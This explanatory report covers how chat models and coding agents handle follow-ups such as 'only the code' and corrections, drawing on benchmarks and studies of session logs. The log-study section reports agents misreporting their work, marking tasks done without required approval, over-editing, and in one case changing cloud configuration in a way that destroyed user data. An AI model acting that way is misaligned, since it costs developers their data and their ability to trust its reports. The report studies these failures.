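# How chat models handle narrow follow-up instructions and corrections in coding conversations

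## What a follow-up instruction and a correction ask of a chat model

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages, and many people use one to write code. After reading the first answer, the user usually writes back. The reply may be a follow-up instruction, which limits or changes what the model should deliver next, or a correction, which tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong or was not what the user asked for. Both tend to be short and depend on the earlier conversation for most of their meaning. Models fail at them by adding prose to a reply that should contain only code, rewriting lines that nobody mentioned, or delivering a function that does a different job. Coding agents, which are language models that can also read and edit files and run commands, can fail in the same ways.

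### A conversation about two medians

A user asks a chat model for a Python function that returns the medians of two arrays. (The median is the middle value of a sorted list, or the mean of the middle two if the list has an even number of values.) The model replies with several paragraphs on how medians work, and with this:

```python
from statistics import median

def medians(a, b):
    return median(a + b)
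```

The function runs without an error, but `a + b` joins the two arrays, so the user gets a single median instead of one for each array. For [3, 1, 2] and [10, 4], the medians should be 2 and 7. The function instead returns 3, the median of the combined values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

The user has not noticed the mistake yet. The length of the reply annoys them, so they write "only the code", and the model sends the same function again without the prose. Then they run it, get only 3, and write "I asked for two medians". Changing the last line to `return median(a), median(b)` would fix the function.

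The conversation is made up, but real models have made this mistake. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) gave five models a very similar request, and all five wrote code to find one median of two sorted arrays.

The two messages contain little information. "Only the code" is a scope constraint, meaning an instruction that limits what a reply may contain or what the model may change. It leaves unspecified which code the user means and how long the constraint lasts. "I asked for two medians" is phrased as a statement about the past, from which the model has to infer that the function is wrong, that the original request still stands, and that the user wants new code now. It adds no requirement to the original request, and it leaves open whether the function should return a pair, return a list, or print the two numbers. A request is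 underspecified if it leaves open a choice on which the user's satisfaction depends. Most users would accept any of the three options here, but someone whose program expects a pair would not.

### What the model receives at each turn

A chat model can usually refer to what it wrote earlier because the application sends it that text again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that each request has to include the full history of the conversation. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes its text generation the same way and tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next input. Both companies can also store the conversation on their side, so that the application sends only the new message. The history still goes into the model, though, and OpenAI bills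 all the earlier tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) in a stored chain as input.

The medians conversation therefore reaches the model as three separate inputs, each longer than the one before:

- At the first turn, the input holds the system prompt and the user's request. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the application's developer or the model's maker places ahead of the conversation, often out of the user's sight.
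- At the second turn, it holds both of those, the long reply with the wrong function, and "only the code".
- At the third turn, it holds all of that, the bare copy of the wrong function, and "I asked for two medians".

By the third turn the wrong function is in the input twice. Only the last message marks it as wrong.

Every message also carries a role label. According to OpenAI's reference for developers, instructions with the system or developer role take precedence over those with the user role, and messages with the assistant role are "presumed" to be the model's own earlier output. But Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. A mistake labelled as the model's own may therefore be someone else's, so researchers can plant a wrong answer in the history and see what the model does next.

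OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives assistant messages no authority. A user's later instruction replaces that user's earlier one if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. Under these rules, the wrong function should have no authority over the third reply, but it remains part of the input from which the model generates that reply. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking of roles, but acknowledges in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

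Sometimes a model misses an earlier instruction because the message is no longer in its input. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An "only the code" from two hundred messages ago may have been cut. Coding agents make conversations longer, because each tool result is added as another message. In the third turn of the medians conversation, an agent's input might include the wrong function a third time, as the contents of a file.

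### How training teaches a model to follow requests

All of this helps only if the model treats "only the code" as a request, which a language model does not yet do after its initial training on large amounts of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that these base models complete text and do not follow instructions. Developers change that in two steps. The first is instruction tuning, in which they train the model on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, while modern systems often use millions of examples, some of them synthetic. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) notes that tuned models generalise better even to tasks they have not seen before. The second step is usually called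 reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

Both steps make the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that resemble the demonstrations and that annotators ranked well. Neither teaches it a rule that the latest message takes priority. If annotators like an explanation next to the code, the model will tend to explain, and a request for "only the code" has to overcome that tendency. A developer may want the tendency, within limits. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lists thorough, educational answers as one reason for a longer reply and wasted reading time as one reason for a shorter one. By that standard, it was fine for the first reply about medians to include some explanation,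 but it is a fault to include it once the user asks for the code alone.

OpenAI replaced that version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version drops most of the style rules, so the passages on length and format are best read as a record of what OpenAI wanted in 2025. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two texts and finds the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. It also notes several new pages on context, which the model should use without overriding the details of a request.

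The change of emphasis still matters for short follow-ups. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must increasingly go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. A model has to do some of this to read "I asked for two medians" as a request for new code, but if it goes too far, it makes improvements the user never wanted. The new Spec also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

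### Four things a follow-up can limit

A follow-up can limit the form of the reply, how much of the code changes, what the code does, or how long an instruction applies. A reply can violate any of these limits even if its code works.

**The form of the reply.** When a user asks for "only the code", a reply that adds three paragraphs of explanation fails, even if the code is flawless. The extra text is a nuisance to a person reading the chat, and it can break the file if a program pastes the reply straight into one. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a developer wants an HTML form and nothing else, with no markdown formatting, and a reply that opens with "Sure!" counts as a violation. OpenAI adds that without the words about markdown, the reply with "Sure!" would be the good one, because the model should assume that a person is reading. So the limit is less clear than it looks. Even comments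 inside the code can apparently count as code. In another of OpenAI's examples, the developer demands only valid JavaScript, and the compliant answer begins with a comment about the environment in which the code should run.

**The amount of code that changes.** Suppose the user had written "change only the return line". A model could rename the function, add input checks and replace the library call with its own sorting routine, and the result could still return 2 and 7. But the user would have to review a page of changes where one line was enough, and any other code that calls `medians` would stop working. This is over-editing, a repair that works but changes more code than the fix requires.

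In a harder case from OpenAI's Spec, a developer asks for type annotations on a function called `find_minimum`, which starts its running minimum at 0 and so returns 0 for any list of positive numbers. The Spec treats fixing the bug as a violation, so the compliant answer only adds the annotations. When the same request comes from a person in a chat, OpenAI still wants the bug left in place, but with a note that points it out. Rejecting the better code is uncomfortable, but it follows from taking the limits of the request seriously.

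The first reply about medians fails because its code does a different job from the one requested, an error called function substitution. The code runs without crashing and would pass any reasonable test of the combined median, so the user has to compare it with the request to find the fault. The correction restores a limit that the first message had already set.

**How long the instruction holds.** Suppose the third reply in the medians conversation correctly returns both medians but adds an apology and a paragraph on what went wrong. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, that reply breaks the earlier instruction "only the code", because "I asked for two medians" doesn't contradict or replace it, and in doubtful cases the model should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant. An instruction like "Change only the return line" more plausibly expires with the edit it was about. The wording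 alone doesn't settle whether the user means an instruction to persist.

Researchers usually design tests of this so that there is no doubt about which instructions still apply. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, uses Multi-IF, a general chat test with 909 three-turn conversations. Each turn adds a constraint, and the reply must satisfy it and all the earlier ones. For coding agents, *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) builds sequences of 5 to 10 turns and places constraints in the project's policy files as well as in the user's messages. An instruction in a policy file is obviously meant to last, but it's often unclear whether a remark in a chat is.

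### Three terms for measuring the result

Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which a model's first answer passes all the tests. The compliance rate is the share of individual instructions that the model follows, whether or not the code works. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether another model's output follows an instruction.

The first two measures give different results for the third reply. Pass@1 counts the task as a success because the function is correct and passes a test that expects 2 and 7, however much apology surrounds it. But if "only the code" still applies, the model has followed one of two instructions, a compliance rate of 50%. A short program could check both of these, while an instruction such as "use more descriptive names" calls for an LLM judge.

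Developers care about instructions that tests cannot check. For *CodeAlignBench*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) showed 30 developers pairs of solutions that had both passed their tests, and asked for instructions that would turn the less preferred solution into the other. This produced a catalogue of 228 instructions. A typical one is to replace a one-line list expression with an ordinary loop, which leaves the output unchanged. The researchers then tested ten models from the OpenAI, Claude and Gemini families on standalone coding problems, with no agent editing files. The models best at following such instructions were not reliably the best at writing correct code.

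## How often these failures occur in real coding sessions

Researchers read logs of real sessions to learn how often people run into these failures in their own work, because invented conversations and tests such as CodeAlignBench can't show this. The large recent collections come mostly from coding agents, because some developers publish their agents' logs together with their code. The best-studied ordinary chats date from 2023 and 2024. In most of this work, researchers count a failure only if the user complained about it, so the results depend heavily on what they accept as a complaint.

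### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository is a project's code and its history). About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor with a built-in agent, such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and the rest on the command line, mostly in Claude Code. Most logs do not record which model was running, so the study does not compare models.

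An episode counted as a failure only if the developer visibly reacted against it. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only next to an instruction in the third. It recorded each episode with quotations and turn numbers. The same model then rechecked the records and discarded those that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. In many of the discarded records, GPT-5.4 had criticised something the agent did, but the developer had never objected to it. In others, the agent seemed to have skipped a task but might have done it outside the log.

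Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93% as genuine. In a separate check of 30 sessions, annotators scored how completely the method had captured the episodes, with an average of 1.77 out of 2. The total is therefore fairly trustworthy as a count of complaints. The classification of those complaints is less reliable. In a sample of 100 records, GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' in 84% of cases for what went wrong and 72% for the cause.

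The table gives the share of episodes that involve each kind of failure. About 30% of episodes involve more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had set | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
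| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

These percentages are shares of complaints. The first row does not mean that agents break 38% of the limits developers set, because the study did not count the limits that agents respected.

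The broken-constraints category is the closest match to a model ignoring an instruction such as "only the code". One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required. In the most serious example, a developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that destroyed existing user data, then proposed changes that would have done so again. The category is defined as covering explicit constraints, yet the record of this episode describes the limit as one the agent should have inferred once the loss was visible. The distinction between broken constraints and misread intent is therefore less clear than it appears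 in the table.

GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of the constraint violations to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, the category used when no more specific cause fits. Lost context accounts for only 4.30% of all episodes, though it might seem a likely cause in a long conversation.

A misread intention often starts with a short request. One developer asked "could we paginate?" and got infinite scrolling, which the agent described as pagination. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page. This is close to function substitution, but the request left the choice open and the agent could have asked. Requests left the choice open in 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes.

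Going beyond the request includes over-editing, which controlled experiments measure more directly, and making edits when the developer wanted none. For example, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent assumed landscape was the mistake and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape and had only asked for an explanation.

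Inaccurate self-reports are probably the most awkward of these failures for someone who has just sent a correction, because the reply reads as though the correction worked. In one session, the developer asked for an item-by-item check that a feature was complete. The agent reported that all ten tasks were in place, and the developer replied with a database error about a missing column. In 27.56% of the self-report episodes, the agent also broke a constraint, typically by reporting a condition as met when it was not.

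GPT-5.4 classified 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes as creating extra work for developers and reducing their trust without damaging the project. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse.

### What happened after the complaint

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) have a resolution visible in the log. The outcome of the rest is unknown, and some may have been resolved, because developers report a failure more readily than they confirm a fix. Many simply go on to the next request or close the session.

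Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% came from the agent after the developer had pushed back. In another 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The 91.49% is partly a result of how Tang and colleagues found the episodes. They included an episode only if a developer had objected to something, so they would usually miss mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained. The figures therefore can't show that agents rarely notice their own mistakes.

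The agent visibly fixed the problem after pushback in about 8.5% of all episodes, and the outcome of most other episodes is unknown. The true success rate of a correction could be almost anywhere above 8.5%, so we can't conclude that pushback works nine times out of ten.

Failures also recur across sessions. After a session with at least one failure, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. This could be because corrections do not carry over to the next session, or because some projects are harder than others.

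### Fewer failures, more of them broken constraints

Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per user turn fell by roughly 0.12, according to a straight line that Tang and colleagues fitted to the daily rates. Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of failures, while the shares of misdiagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank.

Broken constraints can make up a growing share of failures even as they become less common, if faulty code declines faster.

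The mix of sessions also changed, with command-line sessions clustering late in the period. These sessions have 0.051 failures per user turn, compared with 0.132 in editors, so their growth would lower the combined rate even if no agent had improved. It would also raise the share of broken constraints, which are more common on the command line. The researchers therefore analyzed the shares separately for each setting. The share of broken constraints rose in both, and both increases were statistically significant. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was significant by itself, so that trend is much less certain.

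Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes its tests, while following a developer's limits is harder to measure and so harder to reward. This explanation would fit the figures, but the logs can't confirm it because they contain nothing about training.

### Pushback in nearly half of turns

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a growing public collection of agent sessions from developers who have installed Entire.io, a tool that logs the sessions and links them to the code that developers commit (save to the project's history). The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code. The 20,574-session study includes 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two sources are not independent.

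In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. When one user asked for an update to a README file, the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. In one of the worst-rated sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections.

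The 45.7% measures user pushback, which includes cases where the agent did not fail. Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work, and their labelling instructions also treat a change of mind as a correction. "Actually, let's do X instead" therefore counts as pushback even if the agent had done exactly what the user first asked.

The labels are also uncertain. The researchers used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, because labelling each prompt meant reading the whole conversation up to that point, which would have cost too much with a larger model. On 100 prompts that people had labelled, it agreed with them 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all. If that rate holds across the full dataset, 45.7% is about right provided the errors cancel out, but the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67% if they all ran in one direction.

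A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort 74,998 messages that developers had sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In 7.21% of them, the developer redirected an assistant whose output ran but wasn't what the developer wanted. "I asked for two medians" is a message of this kind. Another 24.00% reported something broken, sometimes as briefly as "still stuck". Together, the two groups make up at most about 31% of messages, well short of the *SWE-chat* figure. In 6.14% of messages, developers told the assistant how to behave, for example "only analyze; do not modify the code", though this group also includes messages such as "you decide" that leave the choice to the assistant.

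Most sessions at least partly succeed despite frequent pushback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the *SWE-chat* sessions for success and gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100. Human annotators similarly scored 88 of 100 sessions at 50 or above. However, under the scoring rules, a session with 50 to 69 points still has a significant part unfinished or a known defect. The average score was 73.2, which suggests that users mostly get what they want after some correcting.

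The average is probably too high, because a user who gives up on the agent's work may never commit the session log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6. Their sample is also unusual because it consists of people who chose a new logging tool and let it publish their conversations. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and company code is missing.

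Earlier citations of this dataset give different numbers. The first version of *SWE-chat* had 6,000 sessions and 63,000 prompts, and the 20,574-session study cites it as showing pushback in 41% of turns and interruptions in 5%. Between the two releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the rise in pushback to 45.7% doesn't establish a trend. Within the current version, the rates of pushback and interruption stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Researchers have also used the logs to build simulated users for testing agents.

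### Corrections in ordinary chats

The agent figures apply only partly to chat. Many of the limits that agents broke concern actions that a model can't take in a plain chat, such as publishing a release without asking. Chat users also choose what to paste into their project, so an overlong reply does less harm and they may not bother to complain. Even the two agent settings differ widely, with faulty code in 22.89% of editor episodes and 8.49% of command-line episodes, so there is little reason to expect chats to match either.

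The main source for ordinary chats is WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) counts 587,568 WildChat conversations in which the model wrote at least one labelled block of code. A second source is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 different models. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracted coding conversations from both and split them by topic. Of the resulting 66,371 conversations, 46,864, or about seven in ten, had a single turn, meaning the user never sent a follow-up.

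In a manual analysis of 378 of the longer conversations, models failed to follow instructions notably more often when the user wanted a bug fixed or code reorganised than when the user wanted information. Users also became less satisfied as conversations went on and more turns went into correcting errors. The errors may be why these conversations were long, because users have less reason to continue when the model gets things right.

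In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same pool of logs to classify what goes wrong between turns. The failures include omitting something the user required, doing something the user had ruled out, breaking code that used to work, reintroducing a defect fixed in an earlier turn, and repeating an answer. They then tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Omitted requirements and broken earlier code were widespread in all six. Vague or incomplete instructions from the user were less common, so they do not explain most of the failures.

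Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in just over a hundred conversations on a wide range of topics. In 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback on the model's answer, and little of it was praise. That rate is high, but the sample is very small and the definition of feedback is broad. It includes rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail, such as a label on the axis of a plot.

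GPT-4o-mini detected only 35.9% of the messages with feedback in the same conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. An older log study that relied on a similar model could easily have missed most of the corrections.

Many of the corrections users send concern taste or a requirement they had not mentioned. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to anyone. The rest was more like a user asking for a pasta recipe and only afterwards saying that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the classifications in a sample. If coding chats are similar, about half of the corrections in a log reflect an underspecified request more than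 a failure by the model.

The corrections are still useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. An LLM judged whether the complaint was resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations, so the finding that feedback helps is more reliable than the measured size of the improvement.

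All of this leaves out the users who say nothing. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 WildChat conversations on all topics. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of these conversations had only a single turn, so the user sent no later message that could have contained a complaint. But even in longer conversations, users didn't complain about half of the failures.

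One common type is what Potts and Sudhof call a silent mismatch, in which the model's answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. The first reply about medians would be a silent mismatch if the user had never run the code. A rarer type is the "death spiral", in which the user keeps correcting the model and it keeps producing much the same output, according to a definition reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026). Of the ten most common subjects, software development was the most strongly associated with visible failures, presumably because broken code is hard to overlook. Complaints may therefore be a better guide to failure in coding than in, say, creative writing.

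The WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. To see what has changed, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-turn prompts and collected new replies from GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. But one problem, delivering more than the user had asked for, became more common. The annotating models tagged it in 17.2% of the original replies and 27.9% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

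## Requests for only the code

Potts and Sudhof found surplus material in newer models' replies, and "only the code" is about the shortest instruction that rules it out. A model can clearly violate the instruction by surrounding the function with three paragraphs of prose. Smaller additions are harder to judge, because some users would count a comment, an example call or a one-line warning as part of the code and others would not.

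### What the instruction leaves open

Suppose the model had understood the request for two medians from the start, so that its function is correct:

```python
from statistics import median

def medians(a, b):
    return median(a), median(b)
```

The user still finds the reply too long and writes "only the code". Each reply in the table fits one reasonable reading of that request but not another.

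| Reply | Reading it satisfies | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The import and the function inside a Markdown fence (the lines of three backticks that produce a code box in a chat window) | Drop the prose and give me something to copy | A program that saves the whole reply as a Python file gets a syntax error |
| The same lines without the fence | The reply should be a valid file | A chat window may lose the indentation, which Python needs |
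| The function without its import | Send the function alone, because my file already has the import | In any other file, the first call fails |
| The import, the function and a comment | No text outside the code | The comment is an explanation, and the user wanted those gone |
| The same code with an example call that prints the result | Give me something I can run | The call runs again whenever another file imports the function |
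| The function with a test that expects 2 and 7 | Code includes whatever shows that it works | The user has to move or delete the test |
| The function and a sentence saying that an empty list causes an error | Drop the tutorial but tell me what I need to know | It is prose, and the user said "only" |

In a chat window, the first reply is the best guess at what the user wants, because they can copy and run it, and few people would count the code fence as extra text. Leaving out the import is riskier than it looks, because Python accepts the function definition without it and reports the missing name only when something calls the function.

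In the original conversation the function was wrong, so "the code" could mean either the code in the last message or code that does what the user asked for. Sending `median(a + b)` again fits the first meaning. If the model notices the mistake and sends a corrected function, that fits the second, but a user who has already copied the first version won't know that the two differ.

It also matters whether a person or a program reads the reply. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collects 57,640 prompts that programmers had built into software on GitHub, which it calls transactional prompts. These prompts run many times inside a fixed workflow, and programmers can refine the wording until the output is right, whereas a chat user types "only the code" once and expects it to work.

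Even software prompts often don't state what output is wanted. Basmov and colleagues had a language model annotate their collection of prompts, and an expert checked a sample of 100. The model identified the output type correctly only 60.4% of the time. Many of its annotation errors occurred where it had to infer something, such as that a Python function signature is code. Annotating a prompt differs from answering it, but a model has to make the same inference to answer.

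### Where the extra text comes from

One likely source is the example answers on which developers train their models. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) report from their own experience of producing such data that annotators aim for fully commented code with meaningful names, and for advice in bullet points. A model trained on these answers may learn those conventions and apply them even when a user has asked for something else. This effect on the model is an inference, because the researchers did not compare a model trained on commented code with one trained on bare code.

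Human preferences may push the same way. OpenAI (2024) intended the first draft of its Model Spec to guide the data labelers who create material for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and parts of the draft came from documentation already used for this purpose. So written ideas about what makes a good reply do reach training, and the 2025 version counted thoroughness in favour of a longer reply. But that doesn't establish that labelers reward an explanation next to a function when the user has asked for none. None of the experiments below separates the effects of human rankings and example answers, so this cause remains a conjecture.

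*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a habit can override a stated limit. When Llama 3.1 8B was told not to use colons, it complied in only 65.8% of its answers and kept producing headings such as "Step 1:". When the instruction banned commas as well, compliance was 98.3%, so the model was able to write without colons. A line like "Here is the function:" above a block of code could be the same kind of habit, though the experiment did not involve requests for code.

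### What happens when an instruction runs against training

*Inverse IFEval* is also the name of the test that Zhang, Lei and colleagues built around their account. (IFEval is an older test of whether models follow instructions, using instructions that a program can check.) They listed the conventions they saw in widely used training data and reversed each one to get eight types of instruction. One type requires deliberate typos, another requires a set number of wrong answers, and a third forbids lists and paragraph breaks. "Code without Comments" requires working code with no comments.

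The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Experts wrote the first ones, language models generated more, and experts reviewed the results. An LLM judge scored the replies. The researchers raised the judge's accuracy from 88% to 98%, measured against expert-verified scores, by choosing a different judge model for each type and rewriting its instructions.

They tested 22 models from 2025 in plain chat. The table shows some of the English scores, out of 100, under the paper's own headings. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer.

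| Model | All types | Code without comments | Unusual formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 |

According to the published scores, leaving out comments is one of the easier tasks, with scores from 62 to 86 across all 22 models. However, the paper's overall scores don't match its category scores and question counts. The paper counts 99 English questions about code and 41 about formatting. Weighting the eight category scores by the paper's counts gives o3-high an overall score of 77.3, but the paper reports 75.7. Swapping the code and formatting counts gives exactly 75.7, and the same swap reproduces the overall score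 of GPT-5-high.

So either the counts or the column headings are swapped. The paper classes 20.2% of all its questions, or about 204, as computer science. That is much closer to 198, the stated total of code questions for both languages, than to 82. The headings are therefore more likely to be wrong, though this isn't conclusive. If they are, the English scores for code range from 16 to 73, and leaving out comments is one of the harder tasks.

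Thinking raises Qwen3-235B's overall score by 14 points and its formatting score by 36 points, but slightly lowers its score in the "Code without comments" column.

On either reading, even the best model failed more than one in eight of the code questions. Some of those failures may be unrelated to comments. The sample question in the paper asks for a MySQL command with no comments, no text outside the code block, and variable names made of one letter and a number, so a reply can fail because of a name. The test is also a poor measure of added prose. According to the paper, the reference answers for this type are long because they include explanations as well as code, so at least some questions must allow an explanation outside the code.

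Two results suggest that the low scores come from trained habits. First, Qwen3-235B without thinking ranked 5th on the ordinary IFEval but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. Second, the models can usually produce a compliant answer. When the researchers drew 32 replies to each question from five models and kept the best one, four of the five scored close to 90 or higher. But taking the best of 32 attempts would raise the score on almost any test. Some question types are also hard for ordinary reasons. For example, a request for one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third requires careful counting, whatever the model saw in training.

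The researchers compare these instructions to IQ test questions and do not present them as useful in practice. "Only the code" is a much more natural request. Developers have presumably trained their models on many requests like it, so models may well follow it more often than the odd instructions in this test.

### How a limit can shrink the rest of the answer

A model that obeys a constraint may still give a worse answer because of it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", with and without an added constraint. Six of the eight constraints each banned one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists.

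An LLM judge saw the unconstrained and constrained answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic, from 1 to 10. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average rating for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 8.89 to 6.59, a loss of 26%. Losses ranged from 14% for Mistral 7B to 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but those two figures come from different judges. With GPT-4o as the only judge, the smallest loss was 17%.

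Five of the seven models are from 2024, so most of these results are old. The two from 2025, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B, still lost about 38% each. Larger size did not prevent the loss either, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more than the 8B version. All seven are far weaker than today's leading models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

The constrained answers lost content as well as length. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of the free answers and found 49.8% of those claims in the constrained versions. Ten people with scientific or technical training compared 960 pairs without knowing which answer was which. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell about as much as the judges' ratings, but their ratings for correctness fell less, by 6% to 22% depending on the model.

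One of the constraints is similar to asking for only the code. In a separate test, the researchers told two models to leave out the opening phrase, such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!", but put no limit on the rest of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 18% less comprehensive. Qwen 2.5 7B's became 40% less comprehensive and shrank from 448 words to 113. The researchers suggest that the opening phrase triggers a learned pattern for a full answer, and that without it the model defaults to a minimal one. This would explain the results, but the model may also have treated the instruction as a sign that the user wanted a short reply.

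#### Writing freely first

The models could often write the fuller answer under the same constraint. In a smaller experiment with ten questions and two of the bans, the models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit the constraint. Length rose from 49% of the free answer to 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 52% to 91% for Mistral, and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. These figures measure only length, and the rewriting prompt also told the models to stay comprehensive, which may explain part of the increase.

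A follow-up resembles this second procedure because the model has already written its function without restriction when the user asks for "only the code", and just has to remove the text around it. If the result carries over to code, a user risks less by asking freely first and then asking for the code alone than by putting both requests in the first message. This is an inference, since the researchers tested neither follow-ups nor requests for code.

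Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the shrinking to instruction tuning because the untuned base models did not show it consistently. Under the same constraints, the ratings for the base version of Qwen rose by 7%, while those for Llama and Mistral fell by 8% and 11%. The difference between base and tuned versions is much larger for Qwen, whose tuned version fell by 48%, than for Mistral, whose tuned version fell by 17%. Base models are also less likely to follow instructions, and a ban on commas would not be expected to shorten a model's answer if the model ignores it.

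The researchers could also predict an answer's length before the model started writing. They fitted a linear formula to the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, and it explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length across five instruction-tuned models. It failed on the two base models tested. This fits the idea that the constraint determines a short answer as soon as the model has read it. But a formula that only detected the constraint would also predict length fairly well, because the constrained answers were so much shorter.

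#### One answer at a time, or two side by side

The measured loss depended heavily on whether the judge scored the answers separately or in pairs. When GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from Llama 3.1 8B separately, the constraints appeared to reduce quality by only 3.5%. When it saw the unconstrained and constrained answers together, the loss was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, the loss was zero with separate scoring and 12.9% with paired scoring. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that a short, well-written answer looks good on its own because the judge has no fuller answer to show what it left out.

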